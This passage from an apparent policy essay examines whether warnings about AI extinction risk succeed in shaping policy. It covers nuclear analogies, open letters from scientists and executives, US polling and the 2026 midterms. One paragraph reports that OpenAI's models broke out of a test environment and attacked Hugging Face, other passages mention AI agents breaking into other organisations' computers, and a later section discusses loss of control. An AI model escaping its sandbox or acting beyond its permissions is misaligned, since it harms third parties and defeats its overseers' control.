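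The forecast also depends on which period of nuclear history one compares with AI. Hatz notes that earlier studies mostly examined the 1940s, while recent ones more often examine the inspectors and treaties of later decades. She suspects that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish. Sears compared AI with the years 1942 to 1946, which ended in failure. If 1968 is the better match, when both superpowers were armed and vulnerable, the precedent is a partial success.

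Hatz still defends the comparison because nuclear history supplies ideas for thinking about rivalry, examples of plans that failed, and proof that governments once seriously discussed very ambitious forms of control. These uses don't require AI to be much like the bomb, but a forecast does, because it assumes that the same causes will operate again with similar strength. Her defence therefore gives little support to the argument that AI will follow the same course. Her selection also leans towards scholars who found the comparison useful, since she left out works that discuss it without examining any nuclear case or theory. Ord, one of the scholars she included, points out that events can't be rerun with a single cause removed. Nobody knows, for example, whether the two governments would have agreed in 1946 if the United States had not yet finished its bomb.

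### The charge of circularity

Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure includes an insufficient response by states. The claim that states do too little when macrosecuritization fails is therefore true by definition, and it gives no basis for predictions about AI or anything else.

One supporter of the theory ran into this problem in 2024, after arguing that national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure and so, by definition, leaves humanity less able to deal with the danger. A reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world from a definition. The supporter conceded that the wording was poor and the definition slippery, and added that macrosecuritization could fail while states or others still took effective action. This revised view left open whether the victory of the national account causes macrosecuritization to fail.

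Historians can test the claim that leaders adopt weaker limits on a dangerous technology when they treat it mainly as a contest with a rival. To do so, they have to establish the leaders' priorities from evidence that predates the outcome, such as memoranda and budgets. They also have to measure the outcome separately, for example by counting the weapons destroyed or factories closed.

The events of 1946 and Nixon's decision on germ weapons both pass this test. In 1946, American officials were relying on the bomb before the United Nations commission voted. But both cases could have had another cause. If a weapon is useful, leaders will talk about it in terms of national security and will also refuse to give it up, and that talk may contribute little to the refusal. The best evidence that beliefs matter separately is that the United States and the Soviet Union judged biological weapons in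 opposite ways, though the two countries also differed in other respects.

*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) offers a rival explanation that does not depend on security narratives. It argues that states struggle to cooperate over a new technology because they are uncertain about its effects and differ widely in their capacity to develop it. By the time the uncertainty fades, industries and institutions have grown up around the technology, and the rules harden without changing much in substance. The article's examples are nuclear power and synthetic biology, whose regulation is largely a civilian matter. If this explanation is correct, weak agreements are normal for new technologies, and the warnings about AI could fail even if the United States and China trusted each other.

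The two theories also imply different remedies. If Sears is right, persuading leaders that the technology is a greater danger than their rival should help. If uncertainty and uneven capacity are the main obstacles, such persuasion would achieve little without better evidence of what AI will do and a fair division of its benefits. The explanations are difficult to separate for AI because the rivalry, the uncertainty and the uneven capacities all occur together.

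### Failed, or not yet successful

Sears reached his verdict on AI in 2022, after eight years of warnings. By the same standard, a scholar writing about the ozone layer in 1982, eight years after Molina and Rowland's paper, would have recorded a failure because there was no international limit on CFCs. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol five years later. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. The warnings about AI had not yet succeeded by 2022, which is a weaker finding than failure.

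An unfinished attempt can still fail in several ways. Governments may reject the proposal and move on, as they had with the Baruch Plan by early 1947. They may come to depend on the technology so heavily that no leader will accept the consequences of removing it. Or the catastrophe may happen first. None of these had clearly happened with AI when Sears wrote, although the turn towards national supremacy was already a bad sign.

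"Not yet" is more reassuring the more time is left. CFCs damaged the ozone layer slowly enough that governments could take thirteen years to reach an agreement and still prevent most of the harm. If AI systems that people cannot control are decades away, governments can be just as patient. If they are a few years away, delay could have the same result as refusing to act.

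## Scientists and company leaders as the people raising the alarm

Sears's first test is whether somebody with standing has warned of a threat to humanity and proposed a way out. Many people have done so since 2023, including some who run companies that build AI. The table presents eight of their warnings as securitizing moves.

| Warning | Who spoke | To whom | What they said was in danger | What they asked for |
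|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers, executives and thousands of others | AI companies, then governments | Society and humanity | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Senate testimony, May 2023 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | US senators | The world, in general terms | Licences for the most capable models, safety standards and outside audits |
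| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Nobody in particular | Human survival | A "global priority", with no specific measure |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists and political, religious and cultural figures | Governments and the public | Human survival, freedom and control | A ban until scientists agree that development is safe and the public supports it |
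| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies | The US government | People's ability to understand and control AI | International tools for slowing development, but no slowdown yet |
| Briefing of Congress, September 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field | Members of both houses | Human control of AI | Safeguards within about a year, and slower development |
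| UN briefing, September 2026 | Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others | The Security Council | Humanity and international security | Common testing standards, incident reporting and other joint rules |
| "Superintelligence is Arriving", November 2026 | Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer | The AI industry and the public | Human control and freedom of action | A change from the industry's "default path" |

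The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made the boldest of the early demands, calling on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that the point had come. No leading company agreed to the pause. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some people on the list denied any involvement.

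Altman was more guarded before the Senate that May. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded him that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then told the senators Altman had not disclosed his worst fear. Altman replied that his worst fear was the industry causing significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, a stronger warning than he had given the senators, who could write a licensing law.

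That statement is one sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to open up discussion. Fewer people might have signed if it had made a specific demand. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that professors at Chinese universities signed but Meta's leaders did not. On its own, the sentence would not pass Sears's first test, because it offers no way to avoid the danger.

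The 2025 statement did make a specific demand, a prohibition on superintelligence, which its organisers defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Their press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists politically mixed signatories, from Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, but names no head of a leading AI company among them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said that it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

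In July 2026 employees of the leading companies signed a much more cautious text, an open letter that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to have one later with a third party's support.

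After briefing members of Congress behind closed doors on 16 September, Hinton told reporters that AI was already designing better AI and that "we need to slow down", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that a week later Amodei asked the Security Council for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. None of these measures would stop companies from building more capable systems. Altman told the same meeting that people "could lose control of the future to AI" but also cautioned against "doomerism", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026).

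Wang published his essay on 22 November, two days after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of the company's Claude model. Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint. He argued that the industry's thinking was "lazy" because it treated superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on the default path. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, objected that Wang never proposed that Meta slow down or that the government intervene.

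Company leaders have been more willing to describe the danger than to call for a halt, with a few exceptions such as the heads of smaller companies in 2023. Most calls for a halt have come from scientists and campaigners outside the companies.

### Humanity in the scientists' texts, the nation in the government's

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also used their 25 American texts to compare what experts and officials said AI threatened. They searched government departments' websites for documents that linked AI to national security or new threats, and took expert texts from scientific organisations, think tanks and influential individuals. The press articles came mainly from CNN and *The New York Times*. They used the program Atlas.ti to mark passages with thirty codes, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an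 initial reading. Finally, they read the passages where the most frequent combinations of codes appeared.

Most of the technical and scientific texts presented humanity as the thing to protect. These included the extinction statement and the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists met in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The Dialogues' statements warned of existential risk but recommended research and international governance instead of emergency powers. One exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm. In 2024 he wrote about a danger to the "free world" from rivals such as China.

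Government texts mostly concerned US security, but their tone varied. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times in a 2019 report. The "militarization" code made up 10.67% of all codings in that report and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a body's mandate helps explain such differences. They also consider the administration's politics, since most of the texts about threats date from Donald Trump's first term, but they call that evidence inconclusive. With so few documents, the two explanations are hard to separate.

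Their selection method probably exaggerates the split between experts and government. A search for official texts about national security will find officials talking about the nation, and a group founded to reduce risks to society will usually talk about humanity. The corpus also ends in 2024, before company employees and executives issued the warnings of 2026. The Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, where both researchers work, funded the study. Even so, the split fits Sears's point that nobody can both speak and act for humanity.

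### People who warn about their own product

Campaigners have compared the AI warnings to those of the atomic scientists. Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, promoted an item on the relevance of the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition alongside the pause letter. In the Franck Report of June 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land before using it in war. A month later, Leo Szilárd and about seventy colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it unless Japan had refused detailed terms of surrender. By then the army controlled the weapon, and the petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

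The atomic scientists had lost control of what they had made, and they had nothing to sell. Altman and Amodei can't stop their competitors, but they can still order their own companies to stop training a model, and both companies earn money from each new model. Hinton is more like the atomic scientists. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, according to SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), and he has no AI company to halt.

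Exxon's scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, while the company spent years publicly casting doubt on climate science. AI executives, by contrast, openly warn that their technology could be dangerous. One reason may be that they are mostly talking about future systems, so they are not condemning the products they sell today. Another is that the danger of AI comes from its power, which is also what the companies sell. Warming the planet does not help sell petrol, but investors who hear that a company may soon build something smarter than any human might well want to buy shares in it.

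### Whether their warnings deserve belief

People usually give more weight to statements that hurt the speaker's own interests. An executive who tells the Security Council that his industry could endanger humanity invites regulation and helps his opponents. Agreement among bitter competitors also adds some weight. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that people should heed the consensus among employees of rival companies as a warning.

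The employees also know things that outsiders don't, because they see models before release and can watch how the models behave in tests. They can face consequences for speaking up. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Outsiders can sometimes check part of what insiders claim. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. This confirms that the models could act in ways their makers had not intended, but it doesn't confirm the claim about extinction.

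Some critics suspect that the warnings are hype. Karpf (2025) argues in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* that "superintelligence" is a new label for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities), which he says Altman and his team had spent a decade promoting. He was criticizing an optimistic manifesto by Meta's chief executive, and his point applies best to claims about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Wang's claim that intelligence is no longer what keeps models from surpassing people is both a warning and a boast about the industry. But hype is a poor explanation for the warnings from Hinton and from Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, who has signed most of the major statements and does not run a company that sells frontier models. Readers who distrust the executives can give more weight to these two scientists.

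The charge of regulatory capture, that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, is more serious because it concerns the proposed remedies. In 2023 Altman recommended licences, which large companies could afford more easily than new competitors, although he asked senators to spare small firms. In 2026 Amodei wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs (Willison, 2026). A crackdown would help protect Anthropic's lead. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, which depends on open models, told the Security Council that the world needed open-source AI more than ever. In a follow-up to his essay, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang praised Zuckerberg's call for companies to devote most of their computing power to serving customers, which is what Meta does for billions of people.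 Each of these remedies may still be sound, and people tend to recommend what they understand. But legislators have more reason to believe the executives about the danger than about the remedies.

In *Frontier Panic*, Wakefield (2026) objects to the authority that the warnings create. She says that experts in climate politics likewise announced a catastrophic threshold and claimed the right to govern in the name of humanity's safety. She thinks talk of dangerous "frontier models" makes it seem that only AI companies and safety organisations can govern AI. Hobson and Corry raised a similar worry about elites who speak for the species. Wakefield accepts that AI poses real risks, so her argument is mainly about who should decide how to handle them. Altman, however, told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

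The companies' conduct damages their credibility most. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in the month he signed the pause letter. In May 2025, two years after he proposed licences, Altman told another Senate committee that a European-style system of prior government approval would be disastrous. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to a political fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation. Greg Casar, a Democrat, warned that his party must not let "the AI money silence us", according to a news brief on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Meta has been inconsistent, since Zuckerberg rejected calls from Amodei and Altman for a coordinated slowdown before Wang published his essay, as Notizie.it's *Meta AI* recounts.

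Company leaders answer that competition leaves them little choice. According to experts Nolan consulted, a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind less careful rivals, which is why the employees want a neutral body that could hold every company to the same rules. Bengio rejected this defence at the Security Council. He said the race "is not a law of nature" but the result of choices the companies make, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face breach, so a company can stop for a short time on its own. It is much less certain that one could stop for a year and remain a leading company. But competition does not explain why an executive would lobby against rules that bind every company equally, so lobbying against such rules is a better test of sincerity than refusing to stop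 alone.

### How audiences have responded

In surveys the Pew Research Center published in 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did more than half of the AI experts surveyed. These answers concern the companies' conduct, not their warnings. Somebody who distrusts OpenAI might dismiss Altman's warning as marketing, or might be more alarmed because such a company is building the technology.

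Some legislators take the warnings seriously. After Wang's essay, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more of the industry's scientists and engineers had to speak out before Congress would regulate it, and called for a ban on superintelligence. The lead sponsors of three state laws on AI safety adopted the employees' language in a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, writing that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. These politicians already favoured regulation, so their statements show that warnings from inside the industry give its political critics something to quote, but not that the warnings changed anyone's mind.

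That audience can be narrow. Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of both parties to Hinton's briefing, but SBS News reports that nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican there, Senator John Kennedy, said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be serious enough to act on. He added that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution.

The president matters more than any of these audiences because only he can commit the United States to an agreement with China. Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation on 23 September. At the same meeting, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body and said that governments should develop their own expertise and institutions. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI,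 according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). On 24 September Altman attended Trump's White House dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Unlike the atomic scientists of 1945, who could not get a petition to the president, Altman can speak to Trump in person, but he has not persuaded him to support international control.

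## A public that is worried but ranks AI low

A president who ignores scientists and executives may still listen to voters, and most American voters say they are worried about AI. The pressure this puts on politicians depends on how high voters rank AI among their concerns and what they would give up to make it safer.

Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a danger. Salience is how high they rank it when they vote or name the country's main problems. Willingness to sacrifice is what they would accept in return for protection, such as higher prices or a rival's lead in technology. A voter may tell a pollster that AI could end the human race and then choose a candidate because of petrol prices, so a senator can ignore that voter's fear of AI without losing the vote. If voters rank AI first but won't accept any sacrifice, the senator can satisfy them with a hearing or a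 weak law. In both cases those giving the warning have public sympathy but can't use it to obtain a halt.

### What Americans fear

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI shortly before the congressional midterms of 3 November 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a national survey of adults. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers one by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. The table gives the questions closest to the warnings about survival and control.

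| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| AP-NORC, same survey | Importance of the US government ensuring that AI stays under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
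| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |

Quinnipiac found that 73% of people were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, more than twice the 33% in the ABC poll who saw a high risk of extinction. Both figures can be right, because people can worry about a danger they consider unlikely. The 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned are much closer to the ABC figure, so perhaps a third of Americans strongly fear extinction from AI.

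Far more Americans fear other harms from AI. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centres, and 72% oppose one in their own community. An earlier Quinnipiac poll, in March 2026, found that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education.

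These fears can all win votes for the same candidate, but they call for different policies. A government could keep data centres away from homes, retrain workers and tighten computer security without much reducing the chance that people lose control of a more advanced system. Local limits on data centres would slow AI development only if companies couldn't build somewhere else.

### How the question changes the answer

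Hardly anyone opposes a rule when the question leaves out what it would require and cost. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which promotes AI regulation, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

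Support for a halt depends heavily on which other options a survey offers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The surveys differ in date and sample, but many people who accept a pause when it is the only restraint offered probably prefer something milder. Even so, more than three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop.

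This support remains high when poll questions mention China. Balara's *Fox News Poll* reported in December 2025 that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary of the September Quinnipiac poll, adds that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, but 81% put safety ahead of leading the innovation race. Many Americans therefore accept the premise of national securitization, that the rival matters, but not that the country must build as fast as it can. In these questions, pollsters did not ask whether people would accept an American halt if it gave China the lead, the outcome national leaders fear most.

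The polls provide even less evidence of what people would personally give up for safety. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so they may see a slowdown as a benefit. A better poll would have respondents choose between safety and something they value, such as cheaper goods or their retirement savings. Half of the respondents in the ABC poll said AI was good for them personally, so some people would lose from a halt.

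### Where AI ranks

Pollsters usually measure salience with an open-ended question, because a list of issues reminds people of things they might not have mentioned. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In its survey of 4–19 November, about 20% named the cost of living or inflation and 16% the economy in general, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*. When the Pew Research Center asked voters which subject they most wanted to hear congressional candidates discuss, 29% named economic problems, according to Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*. Ethics in government came second with 9%, so at most 9% can have named AI.

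AI also ranks behind the cost of living in surveys that name it. In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults, half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 74% for petrol and energy prices and 73% for food and consumer goods. That is still slightly more than the 48% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work. But the question measured concern about AI's economic effects, which may have nothing to do with concern about human survival.

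An exit poll gave a much higher estimate of AI's importance to voters, with 56% calling AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports the figure without naming the pollster. Voters can call many issues major factors, so this kind of question can produce higher figures than one asking for the single most important problem. In the AP Voter Poll on the same day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important problem and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump. Sondaj AP în ziua alegerilor*. That left about three in ten for all other subjects. Open questions may understate the importance of AI, since someone who fears losing a job to it might answer "jobs". They are less likely to understate fear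 of extinction, because it doesn't fit an everyday category like that.

### Why people who expected nuclear war seldom named it

Cold War surveys found a similar gap. Many Americans thought a nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among the country's biggest problems. Schuman and colleagues (1986), in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, gave two main explanations. People regarded nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment or inflation was "an important problem here and now". They also thought they could do nothing about nuclear war.

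In late 1983 Americans heard about nuclear winter and watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In a master's thesis on the two events, Powell concludes that nuclear war appears to have seemed no more imminent to the public afterwards. Powell wonders whether the campaigns had failed to convince people or people could not take in any more. In 2016, the FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era*, a guide for disarmament campaigners, still found nuclear weapons exceptionally low on the public's list of concerns.

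Distance probably also explains why people rank extinction by AI low, though less well than it did for nuclear war. Hinton told Congress that it had about a year to act, but Quinnipiac's respondents were judging "future AI systems", and none of these polls asked when people expected the danger to arrive. Rising prices affect people every week. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, reports that petrol cost 34% more in September than a year earlier. Karlyn Bowman, who studies public opinion at the American Enterprise Institute, told Rowland that everyone feels price increases, while more abstract problems don't enter people's daily lives. She was explaining why voters rank the national debt low, but her explanation is close to the one Schuman and colleagues gave. A data centre beside a town is also immediate, which would explain why candidates campaigned on data centres more than on superintelligence.

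Some people also feel powerless over AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, mentioned the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey expected companies to develop superhuman AI regardless of what respondents wanted. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. But people can doubt their own influence and still think that governments could reduce the danger, and the broad support for safety standards suggests that many do. Opponents of a data centre can also lobby their local council, which has no power to decide whether a company trains a superintelligent system.

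If people ignore AI because the danger seems distant, evidence that it is close could lead them to give it more attention. If they ignore it because they feel powerless, more evidence might only discourage them, and a bill or candidate they could support would do more.

### The midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and opposition to data centres helped shape several important races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, where companies are building many data centres, campaigned on voters' unease about them. Brown defeated a Republican senator and Hinojosa the Republican governor. Candidates seldom use limited advertising time on subjects they think voters ignore, so Brown's and Hinojosa's focus on data centres is some evidence that AI had become more important to voters. *Dems made Big Tech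 a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who side with the industry, but also says that national conditions strongly disadvantaged Republicans. Voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran, and Democrats might have won these races without mentioning AI.

Two funding networks from inside the industry took opposite sides. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter rules. Leading the Future, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman support, spent at least $54 million on candidates who favoured light federal regulation. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held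 safe seats, which makes its record look better than it was. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency funds lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning. This count doesn't separate the effect of AI money from that of cryptocurrency money.

The most direct contest over AI regulation took place in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Two others who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats in November with Public First's help. Both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election, as Miller and colleagues note, so voters had few chances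 to choose between opposing positions on AI safety.

The industry responded to public hostility. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported five days before the vote that the industry's political funds were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Brockman had already dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network. Public anger can therefore make the industry harder to support, even when AI is not voters' first concern.

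It is harder to show that extinction became more important to the public. Quinnipiac found that the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life changed little between March and September, despite the summer's incidents. Discussion of AI in the campaign was mostly about data centres, jobs and the power of rich donors. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and said the new majority should protect people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires".

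### Proposals to pause AI or ban superintelligence

In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit systems that surpass human cognition and can resist attempts to shut them down. It would also halt advanced AI development until Congress set up a new agency and the government established safety rules. These would be extraordinary measures in Sears's sense. Common Dreams reported that over two-thirds of more than 1,300 likely voters agreed with the proposal when the polling firm Data for Progress described it to them. The firm is progressive, and people who approve of a proposal when it is described to them may not base their vote on it.

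The bill did not move before the election. Pointer (2026) wrote on 11 October, in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, that neither party's AI proposals were likely to advance soon, because Congress was in recess. On 22 November, Sanders was still urging the incoming Democratic majority to ban superintelligence, pause advanced development and stop the construction of data centres nationwide, according to Common Dreams. Bills that have not become law expire when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again. If Congress passed it, President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the vote in each chamber.

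A Democratic majority can hold hearings and demand documents without his consent. Senator Ed Markey has promised to send technology executives many subpoenas. Hearings could keep AI in the news and give the public more evidence about the danger, but they would not stop anyone from training a model.

### Whether public opinion matters to the leaders who decide

In Sears's theory, the leaders of great powers make the decision. Trump can already ignore the polls, which is one reason to discount them. About two-thirds of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI, but 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approve. The Constitution also bars him from a third term. Voters have more influence over members of Congress, who can't negotiate a treaty with China.

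Another reason is that opinions about a subject people rarely think about can change quickly. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) argues that the public and national security elites think differently about these weapons partly because the public pays little attention to them and knows little about them. Survey experiments find that public support for using them is alarmingly high and easy to change, so Logan suggests that keeping them unused may depend on restraint by elites. Public support for caution about AI might be just as easy to change. It survived a pollster's brief mention of China, but a president who spent months telling voters that China was about to win would test it much more severely.

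The campaign for a nuclear freeze shows that a movement can have influence without making its cause the country's top concern. In 1982 around a million people demonstrated in New York against the nuclear arms race, and the next year the House passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze. The superpowers did not adopt one, though public fear contributed to their later arms cuts. A national average can also hide a committed minority that could decide a close election. For AI, that minority would have to care specifically about loss of control, or politicians could win it over with measures on jobs and data centres.

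Public opinion outside the United States offers less support for a joint halt. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of Dutch respondents. Online samples in China overrepresent educated city dwellers, and the question was about everyday products, so the result doesn't measure Chinese views on extinction. China's leaders also don't face competitive elections, so American voters could at most push one of the two governments towards an agreement. Xi Jinping would still have to see some advantage in it for China.

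## Bioweapon and cyber threats versus human extinction

Governments have acted on some dangers from AI without waiting for voters to demand it. In June 2026 the Trump administration, which opposes a global regulator for AI, told its security agencies to develop tests of how well new models could hack. Ten days later it cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. It was worried that hostile states and criminals might misuse the models, not about human extinction. Scientists and company leaders often mention biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control together, but governments have acted far more readily on the first two than on loss of control.

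### Why loss of control does not look like a security threat

National security officials often assess risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, applies this formula to AI. The threat is whoever has the intention and the means to cause harm, the vulnerability is a weakness that lets them do it, and the consequence is the damage. A terrorist who gets a chatbot's help to grow a virus fits the formula well. Police can look for the terrorist, the company can strengthen the chatbot's safeguards and hospitals can prepare for an outbreak, all without first deciding how powerful AI will become.

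Loss of control fits the formula poorly. FAS points out that threat and vulnerability may become hard to tell apart, because weak oversight of a powerful system could turn the system itself into the threat. In that case, an intelligence agency has no foreign group to watch, and the people closest to the danger are engineers at its own country's leading companies. The main remedy is for the agency's own side to hold back, which security agencies seldom recommend.

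An official also has to believe less about AI to accept the bioweapon and cyber threats than to accept the extinction warning. According to FAS, some people think AI is overhyped, some see it as a powerful but manageable technology like electricity, and others expect autonomous systems that could escape human control. Someone who holds the second view can fully accept the warnings about hackers and terrorists, but would have to change their mind about what AI is to accept the warning about extinction.

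| | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Terrorists or hostile states with AI's help | Criminals or hostile states with AI's help | The AI system itself, whoever built it |
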